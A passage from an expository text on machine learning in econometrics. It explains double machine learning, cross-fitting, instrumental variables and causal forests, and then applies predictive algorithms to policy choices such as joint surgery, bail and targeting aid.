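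Post-double-selection works with methods that select variables. Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues (2016), in *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Structural Parameters*, extended the idea to forests, neural networks and other methods that don't produce a short list of variables. Their leading example is the partially linear model,

$$Y=\theta D+g(X)+U,\qquad D=m(X)+V,$$

where $Y$ is the outcome, $D$ the treatment, $X$ the recorded confounders and $\theta$ the causal effect. The functions $g$ and $m$ can have any shape. $U$ and $V$ are the remaining influences, and neither can be predicted from $X$. The model is only partially linear because the treatment enters as a straight line while the confounders need not. It also assumes that the effect is the same for everyone.

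An obvious way to use machine learning here is to estimate $g$, subtract it from the outcome, and regress what is left on the treatment. This is a plug-in estimate. Double machine learning makes two predictions instead. It predicts the treatment from the confounders, giving $\hat m(X)$, and the outcome from the confounders alone, giving $\hat\ell(X)$. It then regresses the outcome's prediction errors, or residuals, on those of the treatment:

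$$\check\theta=\frac{\sum_i\big(D_i-\hat m(X_i)\big)\big(Y_i-\hat\ell(X_i)\big)}{\sum_i\big(D_i-\hat m(X_i)\big)^2}.$$

If both predictions come from OLS, this gives exactly the same coefficient as an ordinary regression with controls. The economist Peter Robinson studied the version with flexible predictions in 1988.

In the original schooling example, schooling was $D=A+e$, where $A$ is ability, and earnings were $Y=D+2A$, which equals $3A+e$. The best predictions from ability are $A$ for schooling and $3A$ for earnings. Both residuals equal $e$, so regressing the earnings residual on the schooling residual gives a slope of 1, the true effect of schooling.

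Regularisation makes the predictions less than perfect. Suppose it shrinks the coefficient on ability by 20%. The plug-in method subtracts $1.6A$ from earnings instead of $2A$, which leaves $0.4A$ behind. Schooling still contains all of its ability component, so the regression attributes part of the leftover to schooling, and the estimate is 1.2. With the residual method, 20% shrinkage in both predictions leaves $e+0.2A$ for schooling and $e+0.6A$ for earnings. The slope is

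$$\frac{1+0.2\times0.6}{1+0.2^2}=\frac{1.12}{1.04}\approx1.08.$$

| Shrinkage | Plug-in estimate | Residual method |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.02 |
| 20% | 1.2 | 1.08 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 1.4 |

The residual method's error falls faster because it depends on the product of two prediction errors. With 20% shrinkage, $0.2A$ remains in schooling and $0.4A$ remains in earnings beyond what the schooling residual accounts for. The bias is 0.2 × 0.4, or 0.08, divided by 1.04. Halving the shrinkage halves both factors, so the product falls to a quarter, whereas the plug-in bias only halves. Econometricians call this insensitivity to small prediction errors Neyman orthogonality. It offers little protection against large errors, as the last row shows.

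The difference matters for confidence intervals. A standard error normally shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the sample size, but the errors of flexible prediction methods usually shrink more slowly. Suppose they shrink in proportion to $n^{-1/4}$. With 10,000 people, $n^{-1/4}$ is 0.1 and $1/\sqrt n$ is 0.01, so a bias proportional to the prediction error could be much larger than the standard error. The product of two such errors is on the same scale as the standard error. If both prediction errors shrink faster than $n^{-1/4}$, the bias becomes negligible relative to the standard error as the sample grows, and researchers can compute the usual confidence intervals as if they had known the nuisance functions.

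### Cross-fitting

A flexible rule also tends to fit the noise in its own sample, including in the outcomes of the people whose residuals the researcher needs, and orthogonality doesn't prevent the resulting bias. Suppose the earnings rule fits 30% of $e$, the part of each person's earnings that ability can't predict, while the schooling rule fits none of it. The earnings residual is then $0.7e$ and the schooling residual is $e$, so the estimated effect falls from 1 to 0.7.

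Chernozhukov and colleagues' remedy, called cross-fitting, is to compute each person's residuals with prediction rules fitted to other people. The researcher splits the sample in half, fits the rules on one half and uses them to estimate the effect in the other. The researcher then swaps the halves, repeats the procedure and averages the two estimates, so that the whole sample contributes to the result. Cross-fitting resembles cross-validation, and researchers often use five or ten parts instead of two.

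Ahrens, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning*, tested how much each ingredient contributes. In their simulation, built from data on 9,915 American households, eligibility for a workplace pension plan raised financial assets by about $6,889 on average. They then used random forests to estimate this effect in 10,000 simulated samples. Because eligibility is a yes-or-no treatment, the orthogonal method here combines a prediction of assets with a prediction of the probability of eligibility.

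| Predictions used | Cross-fitting | Average bias (dollars) | 95% intervals containing the true effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assets only | No | 644 | 81.5% |
| Assets only | Yes | 595 | 83.4% |
| Assets and eligibility | No | 142 | 91.1% |
| Assets and eligibility | Yes | 47 | 94.5% |

The comparison gives the assets-only method an advantage because its intervals use the true spread of the estimates across simulations, which a researcher with one sample couldn't know. In this example, the second prediction mattered much more than cross-fitting, but the intervals were reliable only with both.

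### When the survey misses a confounder

All of this assumes that $X$ contains the confounders. Suppose the survey recorded a test score instead of ability, and the score equals ability plus random error with a variance of 1. The best prediction of schooling is then half the score, and the best prediction of earnings is 1.5 times the score. Even with these exact predictions and unlimited data, the residual method gives an estimate of 1.67. Without the score, it gives 2, the same slope as the original regression.

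A better algorithm can't close the gap between 1.67 and 1, because the predictions from the score are already perfect. Ahrens and colleagues say double machine learning is useful only after the researcher has defined the effect and understands the assumptions that connect it to the data. Angrist and Frandsen make the same point about their college estimates, which depend on Dale and Krueger's assumption that the choice of college is as good as random among people with similar applications and admissions. They used lassos only to choose between different ways of implementing that assumption.

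Automatic selection of control variables can make a causal estimate worse if the candidates include consequences of the treatment. A person's occupation at 40 predicts both schooling and earnings, so the lasso for each would probably keep it. But schooling affects earnings partly by changing people's occupations, and holding occupation fixed removes that part of the effect. The researcher has to exclude such variables beforehand, because a variable's predictive power doesn't show whether the treatment affects it.

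### How much the choice of algorithm matters

Even when the identifying assumptions hold, researchers have to choose an algorithm, and Ahrens and colleagues show that this choice can determine the result. They revisited a study in which Arindrajit Dube and several co-authors examined how much faster workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, take up a task when it pays more. If workers respond only weakly, employers have considerable power to hold pay down. Better-paid tasks also tend to differ in difficulty and length, and their written descriptions contain much of the information about these differences. Ahrens and colleagues used a language model to turn the descriptions into numbers, then applied double machine learning to 258,352 tasks, using twelve prediction methods.

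Estimates of the percentage change in the time needed to fill a task when pay rises by 1% ranged from −3.9 to 2.1. Taken literally, the positive figure would mean that better pay drives workers away. Both extreme estimates had standard errors above 3 and came from neural networks that explained only about 1% of the variation in filling times on held-out tasks. Three versions of gradient boosting, which builds small trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones, explained about 85% of the variation in filling times and 74% of that in pay. Their estimates were between −0.04 and −0.06. Random forests predicted less well and gave an estimate of about −0.19. The full range therefore overstates the disagreement, but even the random forests implied a response at least three times as large as gradient boosting did.

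A hold-out test can score the two predictions that go into this estimate, though not the causal effect itself, and cross-fitting produces those scores as a by-product. Ahrens and colleagues recommend trying several kinds of algorithm and weighting them by their held-out accuracy. Here the weighted combination gave −0.054 with a standard error of 0.020. They also kept all of an employer's tasks in the same part of the sample, because otherwise the algorithms could have looked accurate merely by matching near-copies of tasks in the training data.

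In smaller samples, even the random split can affect the estimate. Ahrens and colleagues estimated how a hospital admission changes people's out-of-pocket medical spending, using 656 American households. Although there were only eight control variables, including every combination of their values would have required 3,072 indicators, far more than the number of households. For one group of patients, estimates of the immediate increase in spending ranged from 3,204 to 3,486 dollars across five random splits, a difference equal to about 30% of the standard error. The researchers suggest repeating the split and reporting the median estimate.

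For the same patients one survey wave later, the estimated increase was $937 using double machine learning with a random forest and $2,534 using a conventional method with linear adjustments. Both standard errors were a little over $400. Nobody knows which estimate is closer to the truth, but under both methods, estimated spending rises sharply right after an admission.

The theory doesn't settle such disagreements, because its guarantees require predictions that improve fast enough as the sample grows. According to Ahrens and colleagues, no known method improves that fast for every complicated function of many variables, and recent theoretical work suggests that random forests with common default settings may be too slow. A researcher who reports a confidence interval from double machine learning is therefore assuming that the algorithm suits the problem and that no confounder is missing.

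### Predicting schooling from instruments

When a confounder is missing from the data, economists often look for an instrumental variable, which shifts the treatment but has no other connection with the outcome. Angrist and Krueger (1991) used American men's quarter of birth. Children born late in the year tend to start school younger, so they must spend longer in school before they reach the legal leaving age. If quarter of birth is otherwise unrelated to pay, differences in pay between men born in different quarters reflect the effect of schooling.

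The standard method, two-stage least squares, first predicts each man's schooling from the instruments, then regresses pay on predicted schooling. Since the first stage is a prediction, it seems well suited to machine learning, especially when there are many instruments. School-leaving laws vary between states and have changed over time, so researchers can let the effect of birth quarter differ by state and year of birth. This increases the number of instruments from a handful to 180 or even 1,530. Most of these are weak, and using so many makes the first stage overfit. Predicted schooling then includes some of the variation that comes from ability, which moves the estimate back towards the OLS slope.

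Angrist and Frandsen tested several remedies on simulated data modelled on the 329,509 men in the original study. They set the true effect of a year of schooling at 0.1, or roughly 10% higher pay, and arranged for OLS to give 0.207. The table shows the median size of the error over 999 simulated samples.

| Method | 180 instruments | 1,530 instruments |
|---|---|---|
| Two-stage least squares | 0.040 | 0.061 |
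| Lasso, penalty set by cross-validation | 0.038 | 0.056 |
| Lasso, stricter penalty | 0.028 | 0.027 |
| Split-sample instrumental variables | 0.016 | 0.012 |
| Jackknife instrumental variables | 0.013 | 0.009 |
| Limited-information maximum likelihood | 0.012 | 0.008 |

The lasso improved on two-stage least squares, particularly with the stricter penalty, which usually kept only one or two instruments and occasionally none. The table counts only samples in which it kept at least one. The last three methods, which all predate the use of machine learning in economics, did better than the lasso. Fitting the first stage with a random forest did not improve on two-stage least squares, and gave an error of 0.061 with 1,530 instruments.

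Two of the older methods rely on the same principle as cross-fitting. The split-sample method, from 1995, fits the first stage on half the men and predicts schooling for the other half. The jackknife predicts each man's schooling from a regression that leaves him out. Limited-information maximum likelihood instead estimates the equations for schooling and pay jointly. The lasso is at a disadvantage here because many instruments each contribute a little, so approximate sparsity describes the data poorly. It also tends to select instruments that happen to be strongly correlated with schooling in the sample, and these often happen to be correlated with ability too.

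Ahrens and colleagues ran a simulation that suits machine learning better, with 1,000 observations and 200 instruments, only 6 of which had any influence. Boosted trees with cross-fitting were nearly unbiased and more precise than the split-sample method, with a standard deviation of 0.11 against 0.17. Without cross-fitting, the trees were so biased that none of the 1,000 confidence intervals contained the true value. The simulation didn't include the jackknife or limited-information maximum likelihood, the two strongest methods in Angrist and Frandsen's table. Angrist and Frandsen also tried a case in which relatively few instruments seem to matter, using 52 measures of the weather as instruments for cinema attendance. The typical error of limited-information maximum likelihood was still less than half that of the lasso. For the kinds of instruments that labour economists use, the older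 methods have performed better so far.

### Significant results from a meaningless instrument

Machine learning can also be used for the control variables in an instrumental variables study, where Angrist and Frandsen found a more serious problem. They used data from a study of how a third child affects mothers' employment. The study's instrument was whether the first two children were of the same sex, because parents of two boys or two girls are more likely to have a third child. Angrist and Frandsen replaced it with an artificial one, the sum of the mother's age, her education and a random number. Controlling for age and education leaves only the random number, so the instrument contains no information about the effect of a third child.

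Two-stage least squares gave an appropriately imprecise estimate of the effect on weeks worked per year. Its standard error was about 22 weeks, compared with 1.2 for the real instrument, so readers would not mistake the estimate for a finding. Angrist and Frandsen then used random forests to control for age and education. Most of the estimates were large and statistically significant. Some implied that a third child lowers the employment rate by more than 100 percentage points, which is impossible. Another software package produced estimates small enough to look believable.

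The forests average over groups of similar people, which flattens their predictions for the youngest, oldest, least educated and most educated mothers, where a straight line can easily follow the trend. The remaining variation in the instrument was therefore still related to age and education, which are themselves related to work and family size. An instrumental variables estimate is a ratio, and with a meaningless instrument both parts of the ratio should be close to zero, so small leftover errors can determine the whole result. Allowing smaller groups reduced the problem, but in one package it also made the estimates from the real instrument much less precise.

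### Causal forests

The methods so far estimate a single effect, usually an average. The labour ministry might also want to know whether its training course helps some jobseekers more than others. Wager and Athey (2015), in *Estimation and Inference of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Random Forests*, adapted the random forest to this question. A causal forest estimates

$$\tau(x)=E[Y(1)-Y(0)\mid X=x],$$

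the average effect among people with characteristics $x$. This is still an average. Two 45-year-old former bakers with identical records get the same estimate, even if the course would help one and not the other.

In each final group, a causal tree subtracts the average outcome of the untreated people from that of the treated people. If the groups are small enough that their members are alike, each one resembles a small experiment. The forest repeats this with many trees, each grown on a random part of the sample, and averages their estimates. *The State of Applied Econometrics* notes that a single causal tree gives one effect for each group, while the forest it describes gives estimates that change smoothly with people's characteristics.

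Searching for groups with large effects makes false discoveries likely. Suppose the course helps everyone equally and the ministry estimates its effect separately in twenty groups of equal size. The largest estimate will, on average, exceed the true effect by nearly two standard errors, purely by chance. Medical researchers guard against this by naming, before the trial begins, the groups they will examine, but then they may miss a strong effect that nobody expected. Wager and Athey's trees are "honest", meaning that they use one part of the data to choose the groups and another to estimate the effects within them, so chance results that influenced the choice of groups don't inflate the estimates.

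Wager and Athey proved that, under certain conditions, the estimates converge to the true $\tau(x)$ as the sample grows and have valid confidence intervals in large samples. In their simulations, causal forests also had less bias and variance than nearest-neighbour matching, which compares each person with the most similar people who had the other treatment. The advantage grew with the number of characteristics.

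The conditions include unconfoundedness and having both trained and untrained people at every combination of characteristics. If ambitious jobseekers enrol more often and the ministry has no record of ambition, a causal forest will give a biased estimate for every group, and its largest estimates may be for the groups where ambition matters most.

### Angrist and Imbens on finely divided effects

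Joshua Angrist and Guido Imbens, who shared the 2021 Nobel Prize in economics with David Card, disagree about how useful such estimates are. They debated the question in an episode of the video series Nobel Conversations, with the econometrician Isaiah Andrews moderating.

Imbens began with an experiment on the order of search results. Someone looking for a picture of Britney Spears will find it whether it comes first or third, but the position of an econometrics textbook greatly affects how many people click on it. Because there are so many kinds of search, Imbens thought it useful to look systematically for what drives these differences. Angrist said of the effect, "It's causal, but it has no scientific content," and considered this a marketing problem.

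Angrist's example was charter schools, which are publicly funded but free to set their own curriculum. Some raise test scores dramatically, and he wanted to know whether poorer children gain more. But a method that searches through many characteristics might single out non-white children from high-income families with middling earlier scores who attended a public school in third grade but not in sixth. He couldn't imagine why anyone would act on such a result. He also suspected that another model would fit almost as well and reverse the conclusion, since machine learning identifies characteristics that predict well rather than those that really matter.

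Imbens conceded much of this for education. He said that most school programmes probably help everyone to some degree, so it would take very large datasets to detect differences in how much they help, and those differences probably wouldn't change what anyone did. He expected more variation in other settings, such as medicine, where a treatment may work for some groups and not for others, and said that researchers already used causal forests widely and to good effect. Angrist was open to the possibility but knew of no case in which machine learning had produced an insight about a causal effect that interested him. His experiments with Frandsen had produced "very precisely estimated nonsense estimates".

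The ten lassos fitted to house values used different variables but predicted about equally well, which gives some support to Angrist's worry about rival models. Honest estimation doesn't remove that worry, because it can show that a particular group benefited more but not which of the group's overlapping characteristics was responsible. A ministry that only wants to decide whom to train may not need to know which characteristic it was.

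The finer estimates are useful to the ministry only if the course is worth its cost for some people and not for others. If the course costs 500 euros a head and its benefits range from 600 to 1,000 euros, the ministry should offer it to everyone, and a causal forest would not change that decision. If the benefits range from zero to 1,000 euros, knowing who gains more than 500 euros could save the ministry a good deal of money. Andrews agreed with Imbens on using machine learning for the predictive parts of a causal estimate, provided that researchers start from a question and first work out how they would answer it with unlimited data.

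## Policy decisions that depend on a prediction

Double machine learning uses predictions to estimate a causal effect, but some decisions need only the prediction. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues argued in *Prediction Policy Problems* (2015) that such decisions are common and that economists had neglected them. In their example, a policymaker facing a drought has to decide whether to pay for a rain dance, and someone who has seen clouds has to decide whether to take an umbrella to work. The dance is worth paying for only if it causes rain, so the policymaker needs a causal estimate. The umbrella has no effect on the weather, so the other person only needs to know how likely rain is.

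Suppose someone would pay 1 euro to avoid carrying an umbrella and 5 euros to stay dry in the rain. They should take the umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above 20%, whatever causes the rain. Now suppose a rain dance costs 1,000 euros and rain would be worth 10,000 euros. The policymaker should pay for the dance only if it raises the chance of rain by more than 10 percentage points. The policymaker can't work out whether it does from a forecast of a 60% chance of rain, even an accurate one.

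Kleinberg and colleagues write the payoff as $\pi(X_0,Y)$, where $X_0$ is the action and $Y$ the outcome. They assume that the decision-maker knows the payoff function but not the outcome. The payoff changes with the action as follows:

$$\frac{d\pi(X_0,Y)}{dX_0}=\underbrace{\frac{\partial \pi}{\partial X_0}(Y)}_{\text{prediction}}+\underbrace{\frac{\partial \pi}{\partial Y}\,\frac{\partial Y}{\partial X_0}}_{\text{causation}}$$

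The prediction term is the action's effect on the payoff when the outcome stays the same. An umbrella costs its owner 1 euro on a dry day and brings a net gain of 4 euros on a wet one, so the term depends on $Y$, and the owner has to predict $Y$. The causation term is the change in the outcome that the action produces, multiplied by what that change is worth. It is zero for umbrellas. For the rain dance, Kleinberg and colleagues set the prediction term to zero, since dancing affects the payoff only through rain. Adding a fixed fee for the dance wouldn't change much, because the fee would be the same in any weather and the policymaker wouldn't need a forecast to know it.

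An umbrella decision depends only on the predicted outcome, so biased or unstable coefficients don't make it worse. But most actions have some effect on the outcome, so anyone who sets the causation term to zero has to defend that assumption in each case.

### Hip and knee replacements

About 500,000 people on Medicare, the American public health insurance programme mainly for older people, have a hip or knee replaced each year. The operation costs roughly 15,000 dollars, and recovery is slow and painful. Surgery improves the patient's remaining years, so a patient who dies soon afterwards goes through the pain for little benefit. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore treat choosing patients as an umbrella problem, in which the unknown outcome is how long the patient will live.

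They used the insurance claims of 98,090 people who had the operation in 2010. Of these, 4.2% died between one and twelve months later, close to the ordinary yearly death rate in Medicare, so the operations were not futile on average. But a surgeon needs to know which patients are predictably close to death. They fitted a lasso-type regression to 65,395 of the patients, using 3,305 variables from claims made before the surgery, and tested it on the other 32,695.

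They then simulated giving the riskiest patients' operations to people who met Medicare's guidelines but had not had the surgery. To be conservative, they drew the replacements from the middle of the risk distribution upwards rather than from the healthiest. The table scales the results up to all of Medicare. The study gives the last figure only for the riskiest 10%, and the same arithmetic gives the others.

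| Patients replaced | Share who died in months 1–12 | Futile operations avoided per year | Other operations postponed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riskiest 1% | 43.5% | 1,984 | 2,900 |
| Riskiest 5% | 35.8% | 8,061 | 16,500 |
| Riskiest 10% | 24.2% | 10,512 | 38,533 |
| Riskiest 20% | 15.2% | 12,317 | 85,800 |

(The paper's text puts mortality in the riskiest 1% at 56%. The 43.5% in its table fits better with its statement that this group accounts for a tenth of all futile operations.)

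Replacing the riskiest 10% of patients would redirect about 158 million dollars a year. For each futile operation avoided, though, between three and four people who would have survived the year would wait longer. Among the riskiest 1%, the ratio is about one and a half to one. Medicare can't decide how many patients to replace from a mortality prediction alone, because the decision also depends on how much the operation is worth to someone who will probably live to enjoy it.

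Surgery itself can kill, which would make the causation term non-zero. The researchers therefore excluded deaths in the first month, another 1.4% of patients, from the predicted outcome. They also considered whether the riskiest patients might gain most from surgery. Physical therapy, joint injections and doctor visits for joint pain did not vary significantly with predicted risk, which suggests similar need, although these are indirect measures. Some operations may have followed fractures, which leave no real option to wait.

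Health economists usually blame low-value care on moral hazard, meaning that patients and doctors use too much care because an insurer pays. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that doctors who overtreat but predict well would operate on all the healthier, low-risk candidates first. Many of these candidates had not had surgery, so Kleinberg and colleagues think misprediction is part of the explanation.

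### Bail decisions in New York City

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. In New York City, this decision depends on whether the defendant would fail to appear in court (Rambachan and Ludwig 2024, *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*). *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues 2018) examines whether an algorithm could predict this better than the judges. Its data cover more than 700,000 people arrested between 2008 and 2013, according to *Sendhil Mullainathan* (Simison 2025), a profile of one of the researchers.

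Bail isn't strictly an umbrella problem, because jail changes the outcome by preventing the defendant from skipping a hearing. But measuring that effect doesn't require an experiment. Jail cuts the chance of a missed hearing to zero, so the effect on each defendant equals their risk of missing one if released, and ranking defendants by risk also ranks them by effect. This works only for what happens before the trial. A prediction of missed hearings doesn't cover later effects, such as a defendant losing a job while in jail and turning to crime after release.

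The researchers fitted a machine-learning rule to past cases and simulated what would happen if its risk ranking decided who went to jail. In one simulation, failure to appear in court, the measure of crime used here, fell by up to 24.7% with no change in the share of defendants jailed. In another, the share jailed fell by up to 41.9% with no increase in failure to appear. The study also looked at other offences.

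### Outcomes that nobody observed

Medicare can observe when a patient dies, with or without surgery, but a judge has to release a defendant before the court can find out whether the defendant will turn up. Machine-learning researchers call the court's difficulty the selective labels problem, because the outcomes (the "labels") exist only for cases that an earlier decision-maker selected.

Suppose that 100 defendants have identical files. The judge notices that 60 of them have relatives in the courtroom, releases those 60, and jails the other 40. Of the 60 released, 12 (20%) later miss a hearing. An algorithm that has only the files will estimate a 20% risk for anyone with this file, so it will predict 8 missed hearings if the court releases the other 40. If their true risk is 50%, they will miss 20. A hold-out test won't reveal the error, because it too can only check predictions for defendants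 whom a judge chose to release.

Judges react to things outside the case file. Simison describes a 2024 study by Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan which found that mugshots from North Carolina predict judges' rulings, and that defendants who look well groomed are more likely to go free. If grooming is unrelated to risk, an algorithm that ignores it avoids a mistake that judges make. If grooming helps predict risk, the people in jail are more dangerous than their files alone would lead one to predict.

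The bail study's main remedy relies on cases being assigned to judges almost at random, and on some judges being much more lenient than others. Suppose a lenient judge and a strict judge each hear 1,000 cases. The lenient judge releases 900 people, of whom 180 miss a hearing. The strict judge releases 800, of whom 140 miss one. An algorithm fitted to other cases then picks the 100 riskiest of the lenient judge's 900 to jail as well. That leaves 800 people released, the same number as under the strict judge, and the court already knows which of them missed a hearing because the lenient judge released them all. If 55 of the 100 had missed a hearing, 125 missed hearings remain, compared with the strict judge's 140, so the algorithm chose the extra 100 people to jail better than the strict judge did.

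This comparison is convincing within its limits, but it tests a lenient judge and an algorithm working together, because the lenient judge picked the first 100 people to jail, perhaps using information that the algorithm lacks. The comparison also can't test the release of anyone whom even the lenient judges jailed. The main simulations involve releasing people whom the judges jailed, so they need an assumption about how those people would have behaved. The simplest assumption is that they would have behaved like released defendants with the same records, but that assumption fails in the example with the relatives.

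### What else judges care about

A judge might jail someone who would certainly come to court but seems likely to hurt somebody before then. An algorithm trained on missed hearings would treat the decision as an error. More generally, the payoff function in the formula may depend on outcomes that the algorithm doesn't predict, so a judge who seems to predict badly may be pursuing a different goal.

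Kleinberg and colleagues responded by checking other outcomes in the bail data. In their simulations, all categories of crime fell, including violent crime, and a release rule could achieve these gains while also reducing racial disparities. These results answer the two most obvious objections, but the check can only cover outcomes in the records. A judge who releases the sole carer of small children may be making a good decision that looks bad in the data. Leaving race out of the algorithm's inputs doesn't settle whether it is fair either, because other inputs can be correlated with race.

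In a later paper, Ashesh Rambachan estimated that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic errors of this kind when predicting misconduct from defendants' characteristics, according to Courthouse News. The true share could be much higher, but the estimate falls well short of showing that most judges predict badly.

Simison reports that the researchers later built a tool that New York City judges now use. Its effect could differ a lot from the simulated effect, because the algorithm's ranking determined every decision in the simulations, whereas judges can overrule the tool for good or bad reasons.

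In *Economics in the Age of Algorithms*, Mullainathan (2025) takes economics to be at heart about decisions and argues that algorithms change how economists study, model and improve them. In the bail work, for example, comparing judges with an algorithm helps to show how people go wrong. Simison mentions evidence of the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of similar results makes the opposite result more likely next time. Modelling the decision also meant asking what judges want, a familiar question for economists but not one they can answer with a prediction algorithm. Marginal Revolution's *Economics in the Age of Algorithms* (2025), a short notice of Mullainathan's talk on the same theme, lists the need for economists in designing algorithms among its topics.

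Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms*, estimated the value of such tools in regulation, criminal justice, medicine and education. They calculated the marginal value of public funds, which divides a policy's benefits by its net cost to the government. It was infinite in every case, meaning that the algorithm benefited people at no net cost to the government. The three economists call for much more development and careful evaluation rather than rolling the algorithms out everywhere.

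### High risk and large benefit

*Prediction Policy Problems* lists several other uses for prediction. One is to tell workers how long they are likely to be unemployed, so that they can decide how much to save and how to look for work. This is close to a true umbrella problem. Another is to find the young people at highest risk, so that a programme can target them. This looks much more like a rain dance, because the programme is meant to change what happens to them.

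Suppose the labour ministry has 1,000 places on a programme meant to prevent long-term unemployment, and two groups of jobseekers who could fill them.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Risk without help | 80% | 40% |
| Risk with help | 78% | 25% |
| Cases prevented by 1,000 places | 20 | 150 |

A ministry that allocates places by risk gives them all to group A and prevents 20 cases when it could have prevented 150. Its model may predict the 80% and 40% risks perfectly, but that doesn't help it decide who should get the places.

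In the formula, the prediction term is the cost of a place, which is the same for everyone. The choice therefore depends entirely on the causation term, which accounts for the difference between 2 points and 15. Economists cannot estimate that difference from the records of people who never had the help.

Targeting by risk works if the help lowers everyone's risk by the same proportion. A programme that cut every risk by a tenth would prevent 80 cases per 1,000 places in group A and 40 in group B. In the table, however, the help lowers A's risk by only a fortieth and B's by more than a third. The ministry might also care more about group A, perhaps because its members are poorer, but A would be the better choice only if the ministry valued preventing one case in A more than preventing seven and a half in B.

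### Reminding students to apply for aid

It takes an experiment to find out how often the two rules disagree in practice. *Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2023) uses one from the City University of New York. American students have to renew their application for federal financial aid every year. In 2017 and 2018, the university and the non-profit ideas42 randomly chose community college students to receive extra texts and emails about renewing. The reminders raised the share who applied by the priority deadline from 37% to 43% in 2017 and from 38% to 50% in 2018.

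The researchers then asked whom the university should remind if it could reach only half of the students. They used the 2017 experiment, which split 25,167 students evenly between reminders and the usual emails. Because reminders went to students by lottery, the researchers could estimate the result of any targeting rule from students who happened to receive what the rule would have given them. They also evaluated each rule on held-out students.

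Reminding a random half of the students would capture 50% of the gain from reminding everybody. Reminding the half for whom a causal forest estimates the largest effects would capture about 68% (95% confidence interval: 60% to 77%). Targeting the students least likely to apply did very poorly, while starting with those most likely to apply did well, although few administrators would think of them as the students in need.

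The best rule captured around 75% and gave priority to students with a middling chance of applying. It uses a random forest to estimate each student's chance of applying without a reminder, then assumes that a reminder multiplies everyone's odds of applying by the same factor. If that factor is 1.33, a reminder raises a 10% chance to about 13%, a 50% chance to 57%, and a 90% chance to 92%. Students in the middle gain most because they are close to applying anyway. Only 37% of the students without reminders applied on time, so those "most likely" to apply probably had chances nearer 50% than 100%, which would explain why starting with them worked.

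This simple model beat a causal forest, which was designed for the job, because the forest had to estimate small differences in a small effect and its estimates were noisy. Athey and colleagues checked how closely those estimates tracked the real differences, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is worthless, and got values between 0.55 and 0.79. A student's chance of applying is much easier to predict. The prediction was therefore useful, but the researchers needed the experiment to learn how to use it.

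Low-probability students probably responded weakly partly because some had dropped out. Students who were no longer enrolled gained less from the reminders, and splitting students by enrolment separated large effects from small ones about as well as the causal forest did. The university could have used enrolment to target reminders without machine learning, but only once the semester was under way.

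Evidence from other settings is mostly consistent with this. Athey and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Eva Ascarza of a company trying to keep its customers, in which targeting those most likely to leave worked considerably worse than targeting those on whom the offer had the largest estimated effect. But they also cite work by Carlos Fernández-Loría and Foster Provost showing that targeting by predicted outcome can work better when the estimates of effects are noisy. This can happen if the outcome is related to the effect and can be predicted more accurately.

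### Cash for poor households in Kenya

A student who applies on time counts as one success, whoever the student is. But most people think a gain in money matters more to someone who has less, so a government has a reason to target the poorest even if they don't gain the most. *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation* (Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues, 2022) measured how far targeting the poorest conflicts with targeting those who gain the most.

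The charity GiveDirectly gave about 1,000 dollars each to households with thatched roofs in western Kenya, equal to three quarters of what such a household typically spends in a year. A lottery decided which of 653 villages took part. The researchers, including Niehaus, who co-founded GiveDirectly and was on its board, surveyed 4,749 eligible households between 9 and 31 months after the scheduled start of the transfers. They used 16 baseline characteristics, such as household size, to predict how much each household would consume without the money and how much the money would raise its consumption. They then compared two overlapping groups, the half of households predicted to consume least without the money and the half whose consumption was predicted to rise most with it.

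Without the transfer, consumption per person was 45% lower in the poorest half than in the most affected half. But the transfer raised household consumption by 64% more in the most affected half. The conflict was similar for assets and income, though the differences in effect were smaller. Household size was the best predictor of both how well off households were without the transfer and how much they gained from it, with larger households better off to begin with and gaining more. The most affected households were also more likely both to have received a loan and to have been refused one in the past year, which would fit with their wanting to make investments they couldn't finance.

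To choose between households, the researchers used a welfare function $W$ that gives less weight to each extra shilling the richer a household is. For a household with predicted consumption $\hat Y$ and predicted effect $\hat\Delta$, the transfer is worth

$$W(\hat Y+\hat\Delta)-W(\hat Y).$$

The rule needs both a prediction and a causal estimate. In the rain formula, the causation term includes $\partial\pi/\partial Y$, the value of a change in the outcome, which here depends on how poor the household would otherwise be. With a conventional range of values for how quickly the weight declines, the best choice included at least as many of the most affected households as of the poorest. The published version, *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation* (Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues, 2025), concludes that targeting by poverty alone is unattractive here unless the planner's preferences are "extremely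 redistributive".

The answer depends on which outcome the planner cares about. On an index of food security, based on questions such as how often people skipped meals, the poorer households tended to gain more. Haushofer and colleagues think this is because the index works like a per-person measure, and the same amount of money provides more per person in a small household. For a household's total food consumption, there was again a conflict between helping the poorest households and helping those that would gain most.

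All of these households were poor enough to live under thatched roofs, so the study compares the poor with the very poor. It also covers only one programme in one part of Kenya. The transfers helped neighbours who received nothing, but the experiment was too small to show whether neighbours benefited more from some recipients' spending than from others'. The researchers suggest that a government with several programmes might give cash to the households that can do most with it and use other programmes to remove the constraints on the poorest.

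## Predicting present quantities that have not been measured

Haushofer and his co-authors could compare two ways of choosing poor households because surveyors had interviewed thousands of them. Governments often have no such survey. Jean, Burke and colleagues (2016), in *Combining satellite imagery and machine learning to predict poverty*, found that between 2000 and 2010, 39 of 59 African countries held fewer than two surveys that could yield a national poverty rate, and 14 of those held none.

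A government that can't afford to survey every place can survey a few and predict the rest. Suppose it has measured poverty in 500 of its 10,000 villages and has satellite images of them all. It fits a rule $f$ that links the images, $X$, to the poverty rate, $Y$, in the 500 villages, and uses $f(X)$ as its estimate for the other 9,500. Metal roofs, for example, are a useful feature if they are more common in richer villages.

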